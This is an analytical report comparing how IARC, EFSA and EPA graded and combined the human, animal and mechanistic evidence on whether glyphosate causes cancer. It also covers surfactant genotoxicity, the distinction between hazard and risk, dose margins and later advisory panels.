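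Greim and colleagues cited a figure from the other side that has similar problems. An earlier review, commissioned by Monsanto, reported that over 98 per cent of bacterial tests and tests of chromosome damage in live mammals were negative. Combining the two types lets the many bacterial tests raise the overall percentage.

### Injected doses and dying cells

The regulators' main argument is that glyphosate damages DNA only at doses that are already killing cells. Dying cells break up their own DNA, so a test can detect damage unrelated to cancer. *Review of genotoxicity biomonitoring studies of glyphosate-based formulations* makes this argument, noting that strand breaks tend to appear at high or toxic doses while most mutation and chromosome tests are negative.

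EPA describes 19 micronucleus tests of pure glyphosate in live mice or rats. Sixteen found no increase in micronuclei, although the agency's summary says 15. In two of the three positive tests, researchers gave mice two abdominal injections, a day apart, of 150 or 200 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Both doses were above the 130 milligrams per kilogram that, according to EPA, kills half of injected mice. The third test found an increase in female mice that swallowed 5,000 milligrams per kilogram twice, but not in males given the same dose.

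However, the comparison with the lethal dose is doubtful. Laboratories used doses up to about 2,000 milligrams in the seven negative injection studies. If 130 milligrams killed half of all mice, few mice given such high doses would have lived long enough for laboratories to examine their cells. The lethal dose probably depends on the strain of mouse or the form of glyphosate, and EPA elsewhere cites a range of 134 to 545 milligrams. But the negative studies also give the regulators a better argument, because an effect that appears at 200 milligrams in one laboratory and not at 2,000 in another is hard to trust.

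The injected doses were relevant to the mouse tumours. EPA estimated that a mouse would have to swallow 700 to 1,000 milligrams per kilogram to get 200 to 300 into its blood, and mice in several of the lifetime studies ate at least that much every day. The most useful test here was done by the US National Toxicology Program, which fed mice up to 3,393 milligrams per kilogram a day for 13 weeks and found no increase in micronuclei.

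The evidence on strand breaks contradicts EPA's claim that the only positive results in live animals came at "relatively high doses that are not relevant for human health risk assessment". EPA's own tables include a study in which mice that drank 40 or 400 milligrams a day for two weeks had more strand breaks in their blood and liver at both doses, on most measures. The lower dose is below the 50 milligrams at which the EU expects no harm in animals. A later study, which Benbrook lists, found strand breaks in rats given between 0.1 and 10 milligrams a day. Cells may well have repaired this damage, but it occurred at doses that were not close to lethal.

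The results from cultured cells are contradictory. Of the six micronucleus tests of pure glyphosate that EPA lists, four were positive and two were unclear. In two of the positive tests, micronuclei in human blood cells increased only at about 3,400 micromoles per litre (µM), a concentration at which many cells were dying. The highest glyphosate level in farmers' urine that a recent paper cites is about 1.4 µM.

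Results from tests for broken chromosomes conflict even more. One laboratory found them in human blood cells at 8.5 µM glyphosate, while another found none at 6,000 µM. EPA distrusted the first laboratory because it had exposed the cells for an unusually long time and reported almost the same amount of damage from two other chemicals.

### People exposed to spraying

IARC's working group gave considerable weight to three studies of people in Colombia and Ecuador, some of whom lived where aircraft had sprayed glyphosate. The studies covered five groups and found chromosome damage or strand breaks in four. The group singled out the Colombian study, in which the same people had more micronuclei after spraying than before.

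That design rules out fixed differences between people, such as age or sex, and nobody can dismiss the result as the effect of an injected dose. However, the Colombian researchers found no association between the damage and people's reported contact with the spray, and they judged the damage small and probably temporary. People near the spraying were exposed to a formulation rather than glyphosate alone, so the study can't show whether glyphosate or a surfactant was responsible.

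According to Benbrook, EPA included the Colombian study in its appendix on formulations but gave it little or no weight, and did not cite the two studies from Ecuador. This fits EPA's decision to assess pure glyphosate, but that decision left out the only studies of DNA damage in exposed people.

### The effects of surfactants

Direct comparisons suggest that formulations are much more toxic to cells than glyphosate alone. Benbrook gives examples with differences of 20 to 312 times. All but one of them measure how many cells survive, although he presents them as comparisons of genotoxicity. In the one that measured DNA damage, Roundup 360 PLUS damaged DNA in human blood cells at 5 µM, while pure glyphosate did so only at 250 µM. Surfactants in the formulations help glyphosate enter cells, and some are toxic themselves.

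Makame, Aljaber and colleagues (2025), in *Genotoxic activity of glyphosate and co-formulants in glyphosate-based herbicides*, tested the ingredients separately on blood from three men. They used each surfactant in the amount a product would contain alongside a given amount of glyphosate. After four hours, pure glyphosate increased micronuclei only at 100 µM, while the tallow amine surfactant POEA increased them in the amount that accompanies 1 µM of glyphosate. More than 95 per cent of the cells stayed alive, so widespread cell death does not explain the increases.

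The effect was small, though, with micronuclei in at most about nine of 2,000 cells. The increase disappeared when the researchers exposed the cells for 20 hours or added liver enzymes to imitate how the body processes chemicals. The damage from POEA also did not rise steadily with concentration.

Some of the same researchers used the comet assay to test three whole products and two surfactants on human leukaemia and liver cancer cells (Sherif, Nemmar and colleagues, 2026, *Comparative cytotoxicity and genotoxicity of commercial glyphosate-based herbicide formulations and co-formulants*). They used only concentrations at which at least 80 per cent of the cells survived. Roundup Mega lengthened the comet tails in the leukaemia cells at concentrations as low as 0.1 µM, which is within the range found in farmers' urine. But tail length is a less reliable measure than the share of DNA in the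 tail, and cancer cells may repair their DNA abnormally.

The surfactants alone, including the tallow amine that had stood out in the micronucleus test, caused little damage in these tests. The ingredients may do more harm together than separately. The experiment couldn't show whether the products were worse than pure glyphosate, because the researchers didn't test pure glyphosate alongside them. Sherif and colleagues made that comparison in human blood cells in *Assessment of Genetic Damage Induced via Glyphosate and Three Commercial Formulations*. All three products damaged DNA, two of them significantly more than glyphosate alone.

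IARC's description of the evidence for DNA damage as "strong" therefore fits formulations better than pure glyphosate. Studies of the pure chemical have repeatedly reported strand breaks but found little sign of lasting mutations. Even so, the phrase "devoid of genotoxic potential" was too confident, given the results in cultured cells.

### Oxidative stress in people

Laboratory evidence for oxidative stress is more consistent than that for DNA damage, and in several of the experiments IARC reviewed, adding an antioxidant reduced the effect. Researchers have since looked for oxidative stress in people by measuring glyphosate in urine, along with chemical traces of oxidative damage.

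*Glyphosate Exposure, Oxidative Stress, Mitochondrial Dysfunction, and Mortality Risk in US Adults* found that, in a national survey, people with more glyphosate in their urine also had higher levels of a marker of oxidative stress. It cites earlier studies that found similar associations in farmers and in 128 infertile French men. In 227 pregnant women, the association was with AMPA, a breakdown product of glyphosate.

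But *Associations between Prenatal Urinary Biomarkers of Glyphosate and Aminomethylphosphonic Acid*, a study of 161 pregnant women in a corn-growing part of Illinois, found no significant association between the markers it tested and either substance. One of those markers had risen with AMPA in the other group of pregnant women.

Glyphosate leaves the body quickly, so a single urine sample is a poor guide to exposure over months or years. Diet could also affect both measurements, since it changes how much glyphosate and antioxidants people take in. Most people in the national survey probably got their glyphosate from food, so the survey's result is more relevant to glyphosate and its residues than to the surfactants sprayed with it. The farmers had contact with whole products, so their results can't separate the effects of individual ingredients.

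## How three kinds of evidence became one verdict

IARC, EFSA and EPA graded the human, animal and mechanistic evidence differently and used different rules to turn those grades into a verdict. Applying each agency's rules to the other agencies' grades shows that the grades affected the verdict more than the rules did, and that the animal grade had the largest effect.

### IARC's rule in 2015

Under IARC's 2006 Preamble, combining the evidence was close to looking up an answer in a table. The working group graded the evidence from human and animal studies, rated the evidence for each mechanism as weak, moderate or strong, and found the matching category. Limited evidence in humans gave Group 2A if the evidence in animals was sufficient, and normally Group 2B if it was not. Inadequate evidence in humans with sufficient evidence in animals also normally gave 2B. IARC calls evidence "inadequate"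 when the studies are too poor, too inconsistent or too small to support a conclusion either way.

Mechanistic evidence could raise or lower an agent's classification. An agent with inadequate human evidence and sufficient animal evidence could rise from 2B to 2A if there was strong evidence that the animal tumours came from a mechanism that also operates in people, or fall to Group 3 if there was strong evidence that the mechanism does not operate in people. In exceptional cases, an agent with limited human evidence could reach Group 1, but only with sufficient animal evidence and strong evidence of a relevant mechanism in exposed people.

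The mechanistic evidence did not change glyphosate's classification, because the grades for human and animal evidence already placed it in Group 2A. The working group wrote in IARC's monograph only that the mechanistic data "support the classification", and it did not argue for Group 1. Its finding of strong evidence for genotoxicity relied mainly on studies of human cells in the laboratory and of experimental animals.

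A working group could also depart from the table. According to Guyton and colleagues' report on the Lyon meeting, the same experts found only limited evidence, in both humans and animals, that the insecticide diazinon causes cancer. That combination normally gave 2B. But they also found evidence of genotoxicity and oxidative stress, the same two mechanisms as for glyphosate, and put diazinon in 2A. So glyphosate might still have been put in 2A if its animal evidence had been graded lower.

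IARC working groups aim for consensus, meaning broad agreement but not necessarily unanimity. When members' interpretations differ significantly, the group should publish a summary of the alternatives and the support for each. The glyphosate monograph has no such summary, whereas EFSA recorded that one of its experts disagreed with the rest.

### The EU's criteria and EPA's guidelines

EU reviewers also start by judging the strength of the human and animal evidence. Sufficient evidence in animals qualifies a substance for category 1B, even without human evidence. Limited evidence in either humans or animals points to category 2. When the evidence is limited in both, reviewers may choose 1B case by case, and IARC's defenders cited this provision against EFSA.

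The reviewers then consider other factors that make a human hazard more or less likely, such as how common the tumour is in undosed animals, whether it appeared in one sex or both, whether it progressed to malignancy, and whether the doses were toxic enough to confuse the result. Many of EFSA's reasons for discounting the mouse tumours are on this list. But EFSA's experts used them to decide that the animal studies contained no evidence of carcinogenicity, rather than to move an animal carcinogen down a category.

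EPA's 2005 guidelines have no separate grades for human and animal evidence. Reviewers weigh everything together, explain their reasoning in a narrative and choose the descriptor that fits best. EPA stressed that this is a matter of judgement, not a formula, but it gave examples. A chemical could be "Likely to Be Carcinogenic" if it causes tumours in more than one species, sex, strain or part of the body, or if a plausible link with human cancer has some experimental support. A small increase in tumours in a single study might be "Suggestive". A chemical could be "Not Likely" if well-conducted studies in two species found no effect and no other animal or human data suggested one.

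In its glyphosate paper, EPA first evaluated the human, animal and genotoxicity studies in separate chapters. It then combined the three kinds of evidence under headings such as dose-response, consistency, biological plausibility and uncertainty. Most of these headings come from a list that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965 for judging whether an association is causal. IARC's working groups also use Hill's list, but they use it to grade the human studies.

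Under EPA's method, negative animal studies can count against a suspicious result in farmers. They seldom could under IARC's 2006 table, because an agent with limited evidence in humans normally went into Group 2B whether the animal studies were weakly positive, uninformative or entirely negative. A working group could take reassuring evidence into account when it graded the studies, but that evidence had much less influence afterward.

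### Swapping the grades

The table applies the three sets of rules to five sets of grades and shows the agencies' actual verdicts in bold. EFSA's experts called the human evidence "very limited" and thought it too weak to count towards classification, so the table treats it as "inadequate" in IARC's terms. It also treats the human evidence as "inadequate" for EPA, which thought the data on non-Hodgkin lymphoma (NHL) allowed no conclusion.

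| Grades | IARC's 2006 rule | EU criteria | EPA's 2005 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC's (limited in humans, sufficient in animals, strong mechanistic) | **2A** | 1B | Likely |
| IARC's, with EFSA's animal grade | 2B | 2 | Suggestive or Likely |
| IARC's, with EFSA's human grade | 2B or 2A | 1B | Likely |
| EFSA's | 3 | **No category** | Not Likely or Suggestive |
| EPA's | 3 | No category | **Not Likely** |

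The three sets of rules agree in the top row. An EU or EPA reviewer who accepted IARC's grades would have reached something close to IARC's verdict, and an IARC working group that accepted EFSA's grades could not have called glyphosate a probable carcinogen.

The animal grade matters most because lowering it alone lowers the result by one category at IARC and in the EU. Lowering only the human grade makes no difference in the EU, and might make none at IARC if the working group accepted that the mouse tumours came from a mechanism that also operates in people. Lowering only the mechanistic grade would have had no effect, because limited human evidence and sufficient animal evidence were enough for Group 2A.

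The animal grade explains only part of the gap. With EFSA's animal grade and IARC's human grade, glyphosate would still have been classified as a suspected carcinogen in the EU. To leave it unclassified, EFSA's experts also had to judge the human evidence weaker than "limited".

The rules differ more when the evidence is reassuring. Under IARC's rules, EFSA's grades would probably have put glyphosate in Group 3, "not classifiable", which IARC does not treat as a finding of safety. Without strong human evidence of safety, Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic", required negative animal studies, supported strongly and consistently by a broad range of mechanistic data. But most of the studies of oxidative stress, one kind of mechanistic data, were positive.

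EPA's "Not Likely" sounds much more confident than "not classifiable", and it is the hardest entry in the table to justify. EPA's scientists had to decide whether an unresolved association with NHL counted as human data suggesting a cancer effect. If it did, "Suggestive" was the better fit. Some members of the agency's outside panel later criticised how EPA had applied its guidelines.

IARC does not usually reach a harsher verdict than the EU, as it would if its rule were simply stricter. Scientists from EFSA and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment compared the IARC and EU classifications of 53 pesticides. The classifications were equivalent for 29 pesticides, the EU's was more severe for 14, and IARC's was more severe for 11. (These figures add up to 54, so at least one of them is wrong.) However, eight of the 11 came from recent IARC monographs, so IARC may have become stricter,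 or it may have had newer evidence.

Peter Jenkinson, a toxicologist at a consultancy that works for chemical companies, offered another explanation in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to EFSA’s conclusions on glyphosate safety*. He said EFSA had weighed all the evidence, whereas IARC had let one positive study outweigh any number of negative ones. IARC has no such rule, and it normally requires more than one positive result to grade animal evidence "sufficient". Its working groups also consider whether results are consistent across species and organs.

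But Jenkinson's complaint has some basis. The definition of "sufficient" includes a minimum number of positive studies but no maximum number of negative ones. Two positive mouse studies could be enough whether the group reviewed two studies or ten. A careful group would ask whether the negative studies cast doubt on the positive ones, but it would have to use its own judgement to decide how much.

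### How one kind of evidence can affect the grading of another

The grades may not have been independent of one another, although the table treats them that way. The EFSA and German scientists argued that IARC's experts found the link with NHL credible mainly because they had already decided that glyphosate caused cancer in animals and damaged DNA. If so, the animal evidence influenced the verdict both through its own grade and through the grade for the human evidence.

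IARC's procedure partly protects against this because the subgroups review the three kinds of evidence separately before the plenary session. But under the 2006 Preamble, a group judging whether human studies show a causal link also considers "biological plausibility and coherence of the overall database", and by the plenary session every member can know what the other subgroups found.

The IARC working group's printed reasons do not support the accusation. Its summary of the human evidence relied only on human studies and did not mention mice or DNA damage. The same experts graded the human evidence on two other pesticides, parathion and tetrachlorvinphos, as inadequate despite finding sufficient evidence in animals for both, so a positive animal result did not automatically raise the human grade. This is a weak test, though, because there was little human evidence on either chemical.

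A made-up example shows how much double counting could matter. Suppose a chemical starts with a 10 per cent chance of being a human carcinogen, or odds of 1 to 9, and the result from each of the three kinds of evidence is twice as likely if the chemical is a carcinogen as if it is not. If the results are independent, reviewers should multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2, which gives 8 to 9, or a probability of 47 per cent. If they count the animal result again by raising the factor for the human result from 2 to 4, they get 16 to 9, or 64 per cent.

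Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of discarding each kind of evidence because it is unconvincing on its own. They then stay at 10 per cent, when the combined evidence should have brought them to 47. IARC's defenders accused EFSA of a similar mistake, saying it had dismissed all the other signs of cancer and then dismissed oxidative stress because it was not enough by itself.

Because the EU's reviewers attributed the animal tumours to chance and bias, they saw no need to investigate how glyphosate might cause tumours or whether the mechanism would matter in people. They assessed genotoxicity separately but did not investigate other mechanisms further.

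That is a sensible shortcut for the mouse tumours, because nobody needs a mechanism to explain a chance result, but it is harder to defend for lymphoma in farmers. A chemical could cause cancer in people through a mechanism that has little effect in mice, so the mechanistic studies might have helped show whether the human association was real.

The shortcut also fits how the two systems use mechanistic evidence. According to the same EFSA and German scientists, regulators mostly use mechanisms other than genotoxicity to lower a classification, by showing that animal tumours are irrelevant to people. IARC has more often used mechanistic data to raise classifications. By 2008, its working groups had done so for 52 agents and had lowered the classification of eight on the basis of such data.

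### IARC's 2019 rule

IARC replaced its Preamble in 2019 on the recommendations of an advisory group. According to IARC's *2019 Preamble summary statement* (2019), the advisers wanted more emphasis on mechanistic evidence, closer scrutiny of how human studies measure exposure, and more systematic reviews. The revision partly formalised working groups' existing practice. The glyphosate group, for instance, had used the ten key characteristics of carcinogens four years before the Preamble included them.

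Under the new rule, set out in IARC (2019), a working group asks whether it has found:

- limited evidence of cancer in humans
- sufficient evidence of cancer in animals
- strong evidence that the agent has key characteristics of carcinogens

Two of these normally lead to a Group 2A classification, provided at least one involves exposed people or human cells or tissues, while only one leads to Group 2B. The table compares the usual results under the two rules.

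| Humans | Animals | Mechanisms | 2006 rule | 2019 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong | 2A | 2A |
| Limited | Sufficient | Not strong | 2A | 2A |
| Limited | Not sufficient | Strong | 2B | 2A |
| Limited | Not sufficient | Not strong | 2B | 2B |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells | 2B or 2A | 2A |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Not strong | 2B | 2B |
| Inadequate | Not sufficient | Strong | 3 or 2B | 2B |
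| Inadequate | Not sufficient | Not strong | 3 | 3 |

The third row shows the combination of evidence that the IARC working group found for diazinon, so the classification the group made as an exception in 2015 is now the normal result.

With the grades it received in 2015, glyphosate would still be in 2A. But the verdict would be harder to overturn. Under the 2006 rule, critics could normally bring it down to 2B by defeating the animal grade alone. Now they would have to defeat two of the three findings. (If the strong mechanistic evidence came only from animals, defeating the human grade would also be enough.)

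Glyphosate could in theory also move up to Group 1. IARC can now place an agent there if it has sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people, even if the human cancer studies are inconclusive. But the working group had only three studies of people living near spraying and counted two of them as positive, which is probably too little evidence to qualify as strong.

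The new rule has no Group 4. If the evidence suggests that an agent does not cause cancer, a working group can put it in Group 3 and add a sentence describing it as well studied and "without evidence of carcinogenic activity". So even a group that agreed with EPA on every point would have to call glyphosate "not classifiable" and use the added sentence to explain that the evidence was reassuring.

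If a new group kept the human grade at "limited" but lowered the animal grade, glyphosate would stay in 2A only if the group still judged the mechanistic evidence "strong". Otherwise it would fall to 2B. Some of the 2019 guidance would favor a "strong" grade. For example, the route of exposure generally matters less under that guidance, so the group would have less reason to discount a study because researchers had injected the mice.

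Other parts would help the sceptics. IARC now warns working groups to be cautious about relying on oxidative stress alone, because chemicals that do not cause cancer can also produce it. Groups also consider how much other toxicity occurred at the doses tested, which bears on the argument that glyphosate damages DNA only in dying cells. Evidence must be consistent across several experimental systems to count as "strong", and unexplained differences between similar studies can reduce it to "limited". The conflicting results from tests for broken chromosomes in human blood cells might count as such a difference.

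## How much the difference between hazard and risk explains

The difference between hazard and risk explains the disagreement well for residues in food, but poorly for most of the dispute between IARC and EFSA. By the end of 2015, it was a popular way to reconcile the verdicts. IARC was said to have asked whether glyphosate can cause cancer under some conditions, and the regulators whether it does so at the exposures people have, so they could both be right.

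### Who offered the explanation

The World Health Organization (WHO) was the first to need the distinction between hazard and risk, because IARC is part of WHO and other WHO experts had earlier judged glyphosate safe. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Glyphosate carcinogenic?* (2015), WHO had posted questions and answers on hazard and risk by August 2015 to clear up the confusion.

After EFSA published that November, Reuters applied the same idea to EFSA. Its story, carried by the Lincoln Daily News, reported that specialists thought both agencies were probably right "in their own contexts", and that EFSA was concerned with "real life risks". One of them, David Coggon, a professor of occupational medicine at Southampton, had told the Science Media Centre that IARC assesses hazard, while EFSA mainly considers whether a pesticide poses an unacceptable risk when people use it as approved.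 But he prefaced his account of what EFSA had done with "I suspect".

Reuters also quoted Peter Jenkinson, the industry consultant, as saying that the two opinions were "not directly comparable". In his full statement, Jenkinson attributed this to different data and methods and did not contrast hazard with risk.

If the difference between hazard and risk explains the disagreement, we would expect the regulators to have accepted that glyphosate can cause cancer at some dose, and then found that people take in too little for it to matter.

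### EFSA's verdict was about hazard

EFSA also assessed hazard. It concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic "hazard", and it did not propose classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen under EU rules, which classify substances by their intrinsic properties. Reuters quoted Monsanto welcoming the finding about "hazard", which is evidence against the explanation given in the same story.

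EFSA's director, Bernard Url, did not attribute the disagreement to the difference between hazard and risk either. In January 2016 he defended EFSA's work as a "more comprehensive hazard assessment" than IARC's, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Is glyphosate carcinogenic or not?* (2016). He was claiming that EFSA had answered IARC's question better than IARC had.

The Ecologist's *EFSA and EU member states vs. WHO on glyphosate as carcinogen* quotes Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment as finding no carcinogenic risk from glyphosate's intended uses and, "in addition", no grounds for a hazard classification. The first finding is compatible with IARC's monograph, but the second contradicts it. The European Chemicals Agency, which handles hazard classification for the EU, also found in May 2022 that classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen was not justified, according to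 EFSA's timeline of the latest review.

The EU needs a hazard verdict because its pesticide law normally bars approval of a substance in carcinogen category 1A or 1B unless people's exposure to it is negligible. If EFSA had agreed with IARC about the hazard, low residues in bread would not have been enough to keep glyphosate on the market.

The popular explanation may be partly right. EU reviewers try to set aside tumours that appear only because a dose was poisonous, a step that IARC's rules in 2015 did not describe. IARC and the EU reviewers therefore understood "hazard" slightly differently, which might explain why they disagreed about the kidney tumours in mice. It can't explain their disagreement about the haemangiosarcomas, which appeared within the limit dose, or about lymphoma in farmers.

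Coggon made a second point that fits the EFSA case better. He said that how cautious to be under uncertainty is a value judgement, not a scientific question. Two bodies can ask the same question about hazard and still require different amounts of evidence before they answer yes.

### EPA's condition about doses

The explanation looks more promising for EPA. In September 2016 EPA found the strongest support for "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans", but only "at doses relevant to human health risk assessment". It estimated the highest likely exposures in the United States at 0.47 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day at home and 7 milligrams at work. It said that tumours at doses of 1,000 milligrams or more were not relevant to human health. Based on those statements, a reader could believe that glyphosate causes cancer in mice and still agree with EPA.

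Under EPA's guidelines, one ground for a "Not Likely" verdict is convincing evidence that a chemical is unlikely to cause cancer below a defined range of doses.

But EPA stated in the same conclusion that glyphosate had not caused the extra tumours in any of the animal studies, which would make the condition about doses unnecessary. If glyphosate did cause any of them, it is a hazard at least to mice, and EPA should have said so before explaining why people need not worry.

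EPA's outside reviewers, the Scientific Advisory Panel for FIFRA (the US pesticide law), noticed the problem. Their report, *EPA's Evaluation of the Carcinogenic Potential of Glyphosate* (2017), lists several passages in which EPA seemed to accept that tumours at very high doses were related to glyphosate and one in which it denied this, and asks EPA to clarify its position. The panel also pointed out that EPA's conclusion contained both a hazard statement and a risk statement. Because EPA had not carried out a full risk assessment, the panel judged the conclusion as a statement about hazard.

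In December 2017 EPA dropped the condition. It wrote only that the strongest support was for "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans", a descriptor it reserves for data that show "no basis for human hazard concern". It also changed the reasoning in its concluding section. In 2016 it had dismissed high-dose tumours as irrelevant to people, but now it argued that glyphosate had not caused them.

EPA later explained that it had concentrated its revisions on points where the panel seemed to agree, including the need for clarity about high doses. The body of the 2017 paper still contains the argument about doses, as a fallback for readers who believe the tumours were real. But the condition was part of EPA's conclusion for only 15 months, and EPA's internal committee had not used it in 2015.

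### The Joint Meeting of 2016

The clearest example of compatible statements about hazard and risk comes from the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR). Its experts met in Geneva from 9 to 13 May 2016 to reconsider glyphosate and two insecticides, diazinon and malathion (WHO, 2016). WHO planned the meeting after IARC put all three in Group 2A "from a hazard perspective (not risk)", in the words of WHO's *Food safety*.

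The experts concluded that glyphosate does not cause cancer in rats, but they could not exclude the possibility that it does so in mice at very high doses. Taking this into account, they found that glyphosate residues in food were unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people. They reached the same conclusion about residues of the two insecticides in food.

The Joint Meeting did not rule out a hazard, compared the doses, and limited its verdict to one kind of exposure. The popular explanation wrongly attributes these steps to EFSA. The Joint Meeting's verdict is compatible with IARC's, but the two bodies still differed about the hazard itself, because "could not exclude" is much weaker than "probably carcinogenic".

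### How far food is from the mouse dose

Regulators judge long-term exposure through food against an *acceptable daily intake*, the amount they think a person can eat every day for life without appreciable risk. For glyphosate, the EU's figure is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The EU divided 50 milligrams per kilogram, the dose at which it expects no harm in animals, by 100. A factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than animals, and another factor of ten for some people being more sensitive than others.

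Scientists from EFSA and Germany's institute estimated actual intake from more than 10,000 food samples that EU countries had tested between 2012 and 2014. Glyphosate was detectable in 6.3 per cent of them. To be cautious, the scientists assumed that the rest contained as much as the laboratories could have missed. Even so, long-term intake came to about 0.5 per cent of the acceptable daily intake:

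0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 milligrams per kilogram a day.

The haemangiosarcomas appeared in mice that ate 1,000 milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight a day, which is 400,000 times what a person gets from an average diet. A person weighing 70 kilograms would have to eat 70 grams of pure glyphosate every day to match that dose, while an average diet supplies less than a fifth of a milligram.

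That ratio overstates the gap between the animal and human doses, because small animals usually clear chemicals from their bodies faster than large ones. One member of EPA's panel corrected for this by dividing the mouse dose by about 13, so 1,000 milligrams in a mouse corresponds to roughly 77 in a person. The last column of the table applies this correction.

| Exposure | Milligrams per kilogram a day | Times lower than the mouse dose | Times lower, adjusted for body size |
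|---|---|---|---|
| Highest US estimate, people at work | 7 | 140 | 11 |
| EU acceptable daily intake | 0.5 | 2,000 | 150 |
| Highest US estimate, people at home | 0.47 | 2,100 | 160 |
| EU diet, long-term estimate | 0.0025 | 400,000 | 31,000 |

A large margin does not by itself prove that the risk is zero. The same panel member worked out what the risk might be if the mouse tumours were real and risk fell in a straight line with dose. Suppose 10 per cent of mice get cancer from 1,000 milligrams a day. For a person who takes in 7 milligrams a day for life, the extra risk is then

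0.10 × (7 ÷ 1,000) × 13 = 0.009,

or nearly 1 per cent. For the EU diet, the same calculation gives about three in a million.

The straight line may well exaggerate the risk, because it suits chemicals that damage DNA directly, and the EU's scientists thought that glyphosate did not. This disagreement about hazard therefore affects the estimate of risk, but it matters little for food. Someone who fully accepts IARC's verdict can still reasonably think that the cancer risk from glyphosate residues in food is tiny.

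The margin depends on which animal study supplies the starting dose. If the Ramazzini Institute's results in rats hold up, the comparison should start at 50 milligrams or less, and the margin for the EU diet would shrink to 20,000 at most before any adjustment for body size.

### People who spray

Little of this applies to farmers, gardeners and groundskeepers. EPA's highest estimate of exposure at work is 2,800 times the European estimate for diet, and after the adjustment for body size it is only 11 times lower than the mouse dose.

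Seven milligrams is a worst case, and no worker receives that dose every day from birth. For someone exposed to that much on 30 days a year for 40 years of a 70-year life, the panel member's method would give a risk of about four in 10,000. EPA's range for the most exposed workers starts at 0.03 milligrams. But the top of the range is too high to dismiss the mouse tumours on dose alone.

One rat study reported extra testicular tumours at 31 milligrams, less than five times EPA's highest estimate of workers' exposure. But there is good reason to doubt this result, because these tumours are common in that strain of rat and hard to tell from harmless overgrowth. Some of the panel also noted that none of the other 14 studies linked them to glyphosate.

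Applicators also absorb a different mixture from consumers, and by a different route. The acceptable daily intake covers glyphosate that people swallow, while applicators mostly get formulations on their skin. EPA has long assumed that 3 per cent of the glyphosate on skin passes through it, and surfactants may increase that share. EPA estimated applicators' exposure but set no separate limit for skin contact or inhalation, on the grounds that studies of those routes had shown no toxicity. EFSA concluded that applicators needed protective equipment.

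The human studies are a more basic problem for the idea that both sides are right. The farmers in them were exposed to glyphosate through ordinary use, so if it caused the excess of non-Hodgkin lymphoma (NHL) that IARC's working group found credible, it was causing cancer at those exposures. An agency that accepts this reading of the evidence cannot also say that the hazard is confined to laboratory doses.

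Some members of EPA's panel used exposure to argue the other way. They calculated that glyphosate would have to be about 100,000 times as potent in people as in rodents for farmers' small doses to cause cancer, and they knew of no precedent for such a gap. This is a strong reason to doubt that glyphosate explains the NHL findings. The argument is weaker for formulations, which the main feeding studies did not test. Although it starts from exposure, it is about whether glyphosate causes cancer in people at all, so it belongs to the dispute over hazard.

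Better data on heavily exposed people would help. The panel members found no studies of workers who make, mix or handle glyphosate in bulk, which they called a critical gap. One member noted that at least 15 companies had registered glyphosate products with EPA, so there should be enough workers to study.

### What the distinction accounts for, and what headlines did with it

The distinction between hazard and risk removes nearly all of the apparent conflict between IARC and the Joint Meeting over residues in food. It explains little of the conflict between IARC and EFSA, perhaps only part of the argument about tumours at poisonous doses. It fits EPA's 2016 wording but not its 2015 and 2017 verdicts, in which the agency denied the hazard.

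News readers had little chance to see which question an agency had answered, because headlines tended to drop the words that showed it. EPA's own notice, *Scientific Advisory Panel to Meet on Cancer Potential of Glyphosate* (2016), included the condition about doses. DTN, an agricultural news service, also quoted the condition in *EPA* (2016), but its full headline was "EPA: Glyphosate Not Carcinogenic". Reuters' *U.S. EPA says glyphosate likely not carcinogenic* (2016) did much the same. Food Safety Magazine went further and reported that EPA had found glyphosate "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard", which was EFSA's wording from the year before.

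Headlines about the Joint Meeting's verdict also left out its reference to diet. Growing Produce used the headline "World Health Organization Experts: Glyphosate Not Carcinogenic" above a text about eating treated crops. Bahuguna's (2016) headline, *WHO-FAO joint meeting finds some insecticides unlikely to pose carcinogenic risks*, kept the word "risks", but the web page's title included the claim that the joint body "contradicts IARC's finding".

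Fox News also ran the Reuters story that had explained the split between IARC and EFSA as a difference between hazard and risk. The headline there was *mixed message on weed killer reflects reality of scientific uncertainty*, which was closer to the truth than the story's own explanation.

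## What later panels and courts made of the same evidence

Since 2015, other scientists and several courts have reviewed the evidence that divided IARC, EFSA and EPA. European reviewers have confirmed the first European verdict every time. American scientists outside EPA's pesticide office have mostly reached conclusions between EPA's and IARC's. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out EPA's finding on human health.

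### EPA's own advisers

EPA's own Office of Research and Development was the first to question the pesticide office's verdict, in comments made in December 2015, two months after the internal committee signed its report. The research office's epidemiologists agreed with IARC that the human evidence was "limited", and its scientists debated whether "Likely to Be Carcinogenic" or "Suggestive Evidence" was the better descriptor. But the research office does not classify pesticides, and the pesticide office kept "Not Likely".

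EPA then consulted an outside group, the FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel (2017), whose 15 members included toxicologists, epidemiologists and statisticians. They met for four days in December 2016 and heard from EFSA, Germany's institute, seven speakers for Monsanto, and farm and environmental groups. They agreed with EPA about mutations and most cancers, but they split on lymphoma, the rodent tumours and the final descriptor.

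| Question | Members who agreed with EPA | Members who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Is glyphosate associated with NHL? | The data can't settle it, and recall bias probably explains the positive results | The evidence is limited but suggestive |
| Does it cause tumours in rodents? | No, the results are too inconsistent | Yes, weakly, perhaps by promoting tumours that arise anyway |
| Does it cause mutations in animals that swallow it? | There is no convincing evidence that it does | None |
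| Which descriptor fits? | Not Likely | Suggestive |

The panel's summary refers only to "some" and "other" members, so the size of each group is unclear. It records no support for "Likely", the EPA descriptor closest to IARC's classification.

On lymphoma, the members who saw suggestive evidence relied on the meta-analyses and on the higher risks among frequent users. They wanted EPA to write that it could not exclude a carcinogenic effect. Their opponents said the case would have been more persuasive if the relative risks had been larger and more precise, and if the cancer had been a solid tumour that farmers don't already get more often than other people. The first condition is fair, but the second would make it very hard to show that any pesticide causes lymphoma, because farmers' rates were high before most modern pesticides existed.

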